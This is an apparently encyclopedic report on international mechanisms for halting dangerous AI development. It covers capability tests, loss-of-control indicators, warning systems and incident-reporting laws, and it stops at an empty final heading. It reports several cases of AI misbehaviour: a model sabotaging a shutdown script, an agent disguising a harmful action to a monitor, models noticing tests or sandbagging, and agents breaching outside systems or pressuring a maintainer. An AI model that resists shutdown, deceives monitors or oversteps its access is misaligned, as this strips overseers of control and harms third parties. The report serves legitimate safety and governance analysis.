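# Halting dangerous AI development: international mechanisms and the warning systems they need

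## What a halt to AI development is, and what would make it reliable

A halt to AI development is a stop to the training or use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a stated level of danger. One government orders it or several agree to it, and it lasts until a stated condition is met, such as developers being able to show that the next generation of systems is safe. The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come mostly from companies in the United States and China. It is an open question whether states and companies could stop that work quickly enough, and with enough assurance that everyone else had stopped too.

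Much of the detailed technical writing on halting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three of its staff (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), describes the main goal of a halt as stopping the advance of AI capabilities worldwide. It adds that a halt should be designed to preserve AI's benefits and let work resume once it is safe. MIRI's researchers want states to be able to halt AI development, and several want them to do so, so their claims that a halt is feasible deserve more scepticism than their admissions that parts of it are not. They admit, for example, that most of the plans they examined rely on tools with low readiness, which in their grading means that no working prototype exists.

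### Making and running a frontier model

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a large share of everything people have put online. This first stage, pretraining, is the longest and most expensive. In the next stage, post-training, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the program strengthens whatever led to success.

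Developers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody can work it out afterwards by inspecting the numbers. Scher and colleagues stress that developers cannot say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. This complicates a halt, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so a dangerous ability may exist for some time before anyone looks for it.

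AI models are trained on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers connect by the thousand in data centres. The amount of work is usually measured as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most proposals for a halt set their limit in FLOP because anyone who knows which chips will be used, and for how long, can estimate the total in advance. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

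Running the finished model is called inference. The operator loads the weights into the chips' memory, and the model then answers users' requests without its weights changing. An agent, which also runs by inference, is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out long tasks by itself.

### Why training is easier to stop than inference

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Ten thousand chips fill a large building, draw megawatts of power and leave purchase records, while a few fit in a cupboard. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, so an authority that wants to prevent large training runs has a limited number of places to watch. Training usually takes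 weeks or months, so an inspector who arrives halfway through can still prevent the model from reaching its planned capability.

Once a model's weights exist, keeping them is easier than ensuring that every copy is deleted. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Copying that much data over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. Ordinary training also produces many copies, since developers run several instances of a model on different hardware and save checkpoints. A developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that not training a dangerous model would be far easier than containing it later.

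The contrast needs some qualification. A few chips can run one copy of a model, but serving millions of customers takes a great many, so a government could end mass use of a product far more easily than it could end the last private use. Barnett also says the sharp distinction depends on current methods. Some models now become more capable when they run for longer on each problem. If a dangerous result took a very large amount of such running, it would again require big, visible clusters. A model good enough to do AI research would be a greater problem for a halt, because it could improve AI methods through inference alone, with no giant training run for anyone to notice.

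### The dangers, and the dispute over their size

Supporters of a halt cite three dangers most often. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. The second, more familiar danger is misuse, such as people using a capable model to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The third is AI that builds its successors. Scher and colleagues argue that if models automate the research that produces better models, substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years, which would leave little time to discover what had gone wrong. Barnett and colleagues add war between states that fear a rival's lead, and an extreme concentration of power.

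Estimates of how large these dangers are rest on judgement and differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies the present methods, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. There is no record of earlier cases to test these numbers against.

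Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it: how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea of one fixed probability. He wants development to slow down, but in a passage quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He says this because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

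Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and a reader may discount his view for that reason. But advocates of a halt concede many of its drawbacks themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would forgo useful AI, give up the American technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing ahead is worse. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, or who thinks careful engineering can bring it that low, could accept all their technical points and still reject the proposal.

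### Four kinds of stop

Public debate uses "pause", "halt" and "shutdown" almost interchangeably, though the words can refer to quite different acts.

A pause is a temporary stop by one company or one state, which can begin it the day it decides to, without anyone else's consent, and end it at any time. A pause can also be narrow. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in late 2026, smaller research inside the company continued.

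A government order to stop binds every company under that government's laws, including those that see no danger. Amodei has asked the United States Congress to create such a power. According to Mynavi News, he wants the authorities to be able to block a model's training, internal use or public release under clear procedures. Such an order removes the fear that domestic competitors will get ahead during the halt, but not the fear that foreign ones will. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

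An agreed international halt is meant to close that gap. Each state stops the companies and laboratories on its own territory, on the understanding that the others do the same. On the same estimate, an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. An international halt also requires each party to check that its rivals are not cheating, which the other kinds of halt largely do not.

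Shutting down an AI system that is already acting is a different task, because it requires finding and ending the running copies, perhaps on machines that do not belong to the developer. A ban on new training would not do this. Barnett warns that shutdown could prove extraordinarily difficult if a dangerous system could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to stop it. A government might therefore be well prepared for the first three kinds of stop but almost unprepared for this one.

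### Six steps

An international halt in response to a danger has six steps, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Detection: someone notices that a model, or a training run in progress, has reached a dangerous level. The sign may be a test result, an accident or an employee's report.
2. Warning: the news reaches people with the power to act, in a form that they believe.
3. Decision: those people order the stop, or agree on it with other governments.
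4. Execution: operators end the training runs, lock away the weights and, where the decision covers use as well, switch off inference.
5. Verification: each party checks that the others have done so.
6. Maintenance: the stop holds until its condition is met, even as training grows cheaper, governments change and states outside the agreement see an opening.

The sequence changes if states act before any particular model gives them cause for alarm. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on the production of new AI chips, which states could adopt without first finding a dangerous system. Detection then means judging where the technology is heading. They also describe a plan they call the "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. An early halt leaves more time for the later steps than a late one, which would leave very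 little, but governments would have to decide on weaker evidence.

### Two conditions for reliability

A halt works only if every step works. Let p₁ be the chance that someone detects the danger, p₂ the chance that the warning gets through once someone has detected it, and so on up to p₆. The chance that the whole halt works is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of working, the halt has a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance. At 98% each, the chance is 89%, but if just one of those steps drops to 50%, it falls to 45%.

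Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, because the steps are not independent. A company that hides a bad test result weakens detection, and it may well tamper with the monitoring of its chips later. Dependence also makes backups less useful. Two warning routes that each work nine times in ten would both fail only once in a hundred times if they fail for unrelated reasons, but the second route adds very little if both rely on the developer's own account of its tests.

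Unlike the other steps, the last one has no natural end. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If it had a 98% chance of holding in any given year, it would have a 67% chance of lasting twenty years.

All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the reliability of any of the six steps, and the true values would depend on who was stopping what. The product also counts a halt that collapses after three years as a failure, even though three years of extra safety research might have been very valuable. Still, multiplying the figures shows why a list of individually plausible measures does not amount to a reliable halt.

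The other condition is that detecting the danger, passing on the warning, deciding what to do and carrying out the halt must together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. That time runs from when the danger appears, which may be well before anyone notices it. Suppose that a model acquires a dangerous ability on day 0, tests reveal it on day 20, governments hear of it and agree on a response by day 30, and operators finish the shutdown on day 35. If someone copied the weights out of the building on day 25, the halt came too late, even though every step worked. Rival states may need longer still, because a government that refuses to stop until it can check on the other side adds the time needed for verification.

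Nobody knows where that deadline lies. Barnett finds no clear points of no return. No one can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He concludes that governments should prepare early, and recommends measures, such as tracking chips, that would leave them free not to halt. Another approach is to postpone the deadline. Amodei proposes a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Such a wait gives people time to examine a new model before it contributes to its successor, but it would not help if someone stole the model's weights on the first night.

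### The position in December 2026

Companies have so far stopped only voluntarily and for short periods. OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Anthropic has moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January and says that it may wait longer. Governments have no agreement to halt. Their furthest step came in September, when the United States and China agreed in parallel statements to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November their presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according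 to the American treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

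## Recognising danger: signs, tests and thresholds

Detection is the first step of a halt, and it starts from an indicator. An indicator is anything an observer can measure or record, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A threshold is the level at which a reading counts as dangerous. A trigger attaches an action to that threshold, so that nobody has to debate the response once a reading reaches it.

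AI companies already set triggers for themselves. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical gates and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, all of which call for stricter safeguards as a model's measured abilities grow. Each company chose its own thresholds and does much of its own testing. Mengesha also finds no triggers for mixed cases, such as a model that copies itself to computers outside the company but fails to improve itself. A halt demands more than these policies do, because the test results have to convince people who did not run the tests, including rival governments.

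### Capability tests

A capability test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times how long people take to do each task in a large suite, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's first results, published in March 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months.

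A regulator could turn this into a trigger by requiring, say, an outside inspection of any model with a horizon above one working month. In 2026, however, the best models became too capable for the tests to measure reliably. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it admitted that even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. If a model passes almost every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its horizon, so nobody could tell whether it had reached a month.

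In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where judgement mattered. For instance, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

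Measuring task difficulty by the time people need also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the doubling time robust but calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a model with a measured horizon of 100 hours might have a true horizon as low as 43 hours or as high as 230. Such an error hardly affects the trend, but it matters for a trigger set at a specific horizon.

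Test results can also change faster than governments can meet. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top level of its cyber scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company gave the model that rating on 1 September. The model may not have changed in those 25 days, since OpenAI may simply have finished its assessment. A government that wanted to act early would have had to do so when OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

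### Measuring AI's share in AI research

Tests of individual models can miss a change in the overall pace of AI development. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, based on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration but called the figure uncertain. It found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress over the coming year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

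This warning came late, because the acceleration was a year old by the time outsiders could read about it. It also depended on Anthropic's consent. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and that METR said the public version lacked some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The estimate ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3, so if a treaty set its threshold at a doubling of speed, these data could not show whether Anthropic had passed it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, reading the report alongside Anthropic's own policy, thinks the company has already crossed the line the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

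The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He also argues that at OpenAI the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters' curves predicted. His critique uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not released figures in the same detail, so it does not directly contradict METR's finding there. But it is a good reason not to trigger a halt based on a benchmark extrapolation alone. The objection is weaker for hacking because, as in coding, a machine can often check whether an attempt worked.

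### Signs of loss of control

Capability tests show what a model can do when someone asks. Loss of control also depends on what it does unasked. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrow a method from intelligence agencies called indications and warning. An indicator, in their usage, is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has. They name seven indicators:

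- scheming, the covert pursuit of its own goals by a model that appears compliant
- manipulation of people, and coordination with other AI systems to get round human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as computer access
- goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that the developers did not intend
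- drift, the gradual loss of safe behaviour over time

Six warning levels run from 0, with no warning signs anywhere, to 5, where the means of control have failed and harm is spreading. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use.

In one experiment, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, let a model work on a task while a script prepared to shut down its environment. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it for some models. An experiment like this can expose a tendency before it does damage, but it gives little idea of how often the tendency would appear in ordinary use.

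Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to combine many such signs into one number. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control, all at the same time. Their score is

LoC = M × C × E

Here M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is monitoring evasion, each on a scale from 0 to 1. M averages curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth or safety). C averages autonomy, cyber capability and abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. E averages situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), deception, persuasion and sabotage of monitoring. The 13 aspect scores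 come from 29 tasks. A model with M = 0.5, C = 0.6 and E = 0.4 would score 0.12, the product of the three, and halving any one of them would halve the score.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten Chinese ones, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 and did not simply follow capability. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini was more prone to dangerous behaviour. Extended reasoning raised the motive score by 18–33% in the Qwen models that they could run with and without it.

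To test whether the score predicts failures, the team wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variants each. In one, an agent running short of memory on a shared machine can kill a competing program and describe this to the monitor as routine housekeeping. A case counted as a failure if the agent took the dangerous action and the monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual scenarios it dropped to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

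This work is promising but falls well short of a trigger. With 13 models, a standard 95% interval around the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Evading a monitor counts towards both the score and the failure rate, so some correlation was likely from the start. Some prompts also push the model towards the behaviour. In one published example, the instructions tell the agent to hide a copy of an attack program before deleting the original, so a "failure" looks more like obeying a bad order than forming a bad goal. In one of the curiosity tasks, asking a user to clarify an ambiguous question counts towards misaligned motive. Huang and colleagues consider scores up to 0.17 less than substantial, but they do not derive a value at which danger begins.

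The score is more useful for deciding where to look for problems. When the team retrained one Qwen model on its three weakest aspects of motive and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, the failure rate fell from 32% to 22%.

### Models that notice the test

Behavioural tests rely on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, which covered recognising their stage of development and finding the monitoring script among their files. They averaged only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage. It seems that current models often recognise when they are being watched but seldom exploit this.

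The low sandbagging figure is only partly reassuring. The researchers measured it by comparing a model's answers under a prompt that announced a test, or a penalty for scoring too high, with its answers under a prompt that did neither. A model that suspected a test and held back in both cases would show no difference. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite other experiments in which models complied when they were plainly being evaluated and changed their approach once oversight appeared to relax. They conclude that one-off tests will not be enough for the next generation of systems, and that developers will have to keep monitoring models in use.

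Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of danger. This source of evidence may be shrinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15–40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and had estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. If a model can solve a half-hour problem without writing anything down, a monitor that relies on its written reasoning may miss the plan altogether. The estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the test suite's ceiling.

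### Records of real incidents

Incidents on live systems are harder to dismiss as laboratory artefacts. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) recounts that on 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against misuse, but they had not asked for such actions.

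Records of this sort omit incidents that nobody notices or discloses. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had reached the internet during attacks that breached the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Totals are even harder to interpret, because they can rise when models behave worse, when more people use agents, or when more people report what they see. According to an anonymous web page, 0dev, the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects public reports, had recorded 1,664 cases by August 2026 in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions.

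Even when an incident is well documented, its severity rating can be disputed. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated the summer's incidents, which included the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, at Level 2 of its own scale. Yet the scale lists two or more indicators in the same system under Level 3, and three or more in a single case under Level 4. IST found three in the British case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Level 4 also lists widespread incidents and measurable harm, and IST reported neither for that case. The lower rating is therefore defensible if a level requires all its conditions, but the wording does not make clear whether it does. If governments had agreed to halt development at Level 3, they could have spent August disputing whether that level had been reached.

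### A two-layer warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a way to combine these kinds of evidence and link them to actions. It follows the model of bank regulation after the 2008 crash, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta applies this model to the AI systems that companies use internally, because these often include the most capable versions and current law mostly doesn't cover them.

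In the first layer, Layer A, a finder files a structured report on a dangerous capability, a sign of loss of control, a security breach or a hidden fault in a model's training. The finder may be a company's tester, an outside researcher or a government evaluator. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and looks for patterns across companies, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two of them. The coordinator then passes each report to a standing group of defenders, who already have a plan for that type of threat. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, do the technical work, but concedes that neither can currently compel anyone to report.

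Layer B sets the strength of a model's safeguards from three measurements. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A, between 0 and 1, is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R, also between 0 and 1, is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model to expose its weaknesses:

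CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each evaluator i, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence from the company, and α is a weight for access. The access weight ranges from 0.2 for someone who can only send the model questions to 1.0 for someone who can examine the model's parameters. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for the ARS.

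In a worked example, an imaginary research agent called Model X was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Multiplying this by the best estimates for autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, the regulator instead uses the top of each range (0.85 and 0.25), which roughly doubles the ECAR.

| Indicator | Model X | Illustrative limit | Result |
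|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | top tier from 5 × 10²⁵ | strictest tier |
| CRTH | 588 weighted hours, from 1,680 actual hours | at least 1,000 | too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | at least 0.75 | too fragile |

The company must then isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing to production software, freeze its user base and tools, and admit independent evaluators.

A fourth indicator, the Capability Surge Index, covers the whole industry. It tracks how fast total ECAR is rising across the most important companies, how fast benchmark results are improving, and whether danger thresholds have been crossed. A rise in the index is meant to lead to tighter requirements for everyone, but not automatically. Under Mehta's proposal, the coordinator must respond to the index in public but keeps the final decision, an arrangement called guided discretion. For a single model,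 by contrast, a failed danger test can tighten the controls immediately.

Mehta reports no experiments, treats every limit in the example as illustrative and assumes that companies comply. The paper names seven ways the system could fail, including capture of the regulator by industry, abuse of its powers by the state, and gaming of the metrics, which Mehta considers the most important. A company could game the metrics in the example, where Model X is 412 weighted hours short. The company's own testers, whose hours carry a weight of 0.3, could make up the shortfall by working about 1,370 more hours, with no further outside scrutiny, unless the regulator discounted repeated tests, as Mehta recommends.

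A more basic weakness of ECAR is that it multiplies by reach (R), so a confined model scores low, yet the summer's break-ins began with models that their developers believed were confined. Mehta would set a minimum R for highly capable models, but the protection this gives depends on the minimum chosen, and nobody has yet chosen one.

### False alarms

Suppose 1 training run in 200 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous runs but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 20,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 safe runs. Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 8%, are true. Safe runs are so much more common that a 5% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

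Nobody knows what proportion of runs are dangerous, and that proportion greatly affects how often the test's warnings are correct. If inspectors tested only the largest runs and 1 in 10 of those was dangerous, two out of three warnings from the same test would be correct.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. There are about 11 false alarms for each true one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one dangerous run outweighs the harm of 11 needless stops. Anyone who takes catastrophe seriously would accept that many false alarms if each one only suspended a single run for two weeks. A worldwide halt lasting years would be harder to justify, and after a few mistakes governments would probably start ignoring the alarms. Mengesha points out that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives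 let harm build up unseen.

An automatic trigger therefore makes most sense for steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed, such as suspending the run and locking away its weights. Larger steps can wait for a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, 81 dangerous runs and about 50 safe ones will fail both, so 62% of the remaining alarms will be true. However, 19 dangerous runs will be missed instead of 10.

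It is hard to design two tests whose errors are unrelated. If the second test also flags half the safe runs that the first wrongly flagged, nearly 500 safe runs will fail both, and only 14% of the runs that fail both will be dangerous. A second team running the same benchmark adds little, but one that examines the model's internals or interviews the staff may add a lot. Such work takes time; METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. If the run continues during the second check, the danger may become irreversible before the check is finished.

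### Whether a disaster would come in time

Mengesha notes that many researchers expect costly restrictions to become politically possible only after a harmful incident or a near miss, often called a warning shot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think it is unwise to count on one, and explain why in *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

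Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After an attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, companies might demand permission to move faster on AI that defends against pandemics. Smaller signs lose their force through repetition, because by the time a model tries a little harder to escape, people are used to escape attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19, which did not bring a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses deadlier, even though a laboratory accident remained a possible cause.

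Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of IST's warning scale, expects danger to arrive more gradually. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control "happens incrementally" and that a model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and eventually act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. This would give observers several chances to notice a problem, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that early detection allows people to step in before serious harm. Tkeshelashvili was not replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, but they disagree on whether useful warnings are likely.

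The events of 2026 fit the view that danger emerges gradually fairly well. Worrying behaviour spread from experiments to live systems before it did great damage, and OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle as the model that broke into Hugging Face. The low sandbagging scores also suggest that present models rarely hide what they can do. But all this evidence comes from models that are poor at concealment, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about models that are good at it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also concede that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used.

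The political response gives both sides some support. After the Hugging Face attack, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and in September it briefly paused its most advanced training. This was more than the collective shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares described in response to earlier signs, but no government ordered a halt. It remains unknown whether a really dangerous system would show that it was dangerous while people could still contain it, and no test described so far can settle that.

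Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor disaster might lead to a ban. As a precedent, they cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some officials already wanted to topple its government and used the attacks as an opportunity to do so. A ban on superintelligence would likewise need people in several governments who already have a plan.

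Mengesha suggests collecting such plans in a public registry. Companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do in a given scenario, and might post bonds, forfeited if they failed to act. Mengesha is responding to experiments on climate cooperation, in which people who wanted to avoid a catastrophe stopped contributing once they were unsure where the threshold lay, partly because they no longer expected others to contribute. A registry could show each party what the others intend to do, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

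## How warnings pass between companies, governments and rival states

A warning that starts with an engineer in San Francisco must be passed on at least four times to reach the president of China. The engineer tells the company's managers, the company tells its own government, American officials tell Chinese ones, and those officials tell Xi Jinping. Each step takes time, and at each one somebody may decide the matter is not serious enough to pass on. Some laws now require companies to tell governments. The American and Chinese governments have only an agreement, made in September 2026, to set up a line between them.

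### From the engineer to the authorities

Companies mostly set their own rules for how staff raise warnings internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage the gravest risks and who report a specific and substantial danger to a superior, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. An engineer who finds a fault while doing other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous reporting line, but they need to tell their directors about the reports only once a quarter.

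Three laws set out when a developer of frontier AI must tell a government about an incident.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | the European Commission's AI Office | "without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | in force |
| California's SB 53 | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | in force |
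| New York's RAISE Act | a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code gives developers 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

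The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes and hurts nobody, the developer need not report it unless the model deceived the developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute almost every term in that definition. The European code is broader, since it counts a model copying its own weights as a cybersecurity breach.

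An alarming test result does not count as an incident either. The closest thing to a duty to report such a result is in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. In the time between two summaries, a developer could test a model, get a worrying result and move on to training the model's successor.

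California's officials may pass incident reports on to the federal government but do not have to. The federal government has no general reporting requirement of its own, as Mehta conceded when proposing a national coordinator. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give network operators only hours to report a major incident. However, they are aimed at operators whose own networks or data are harmed, so they are rather poorly suited to a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, examined the public record of 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

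### Two warnings, timed

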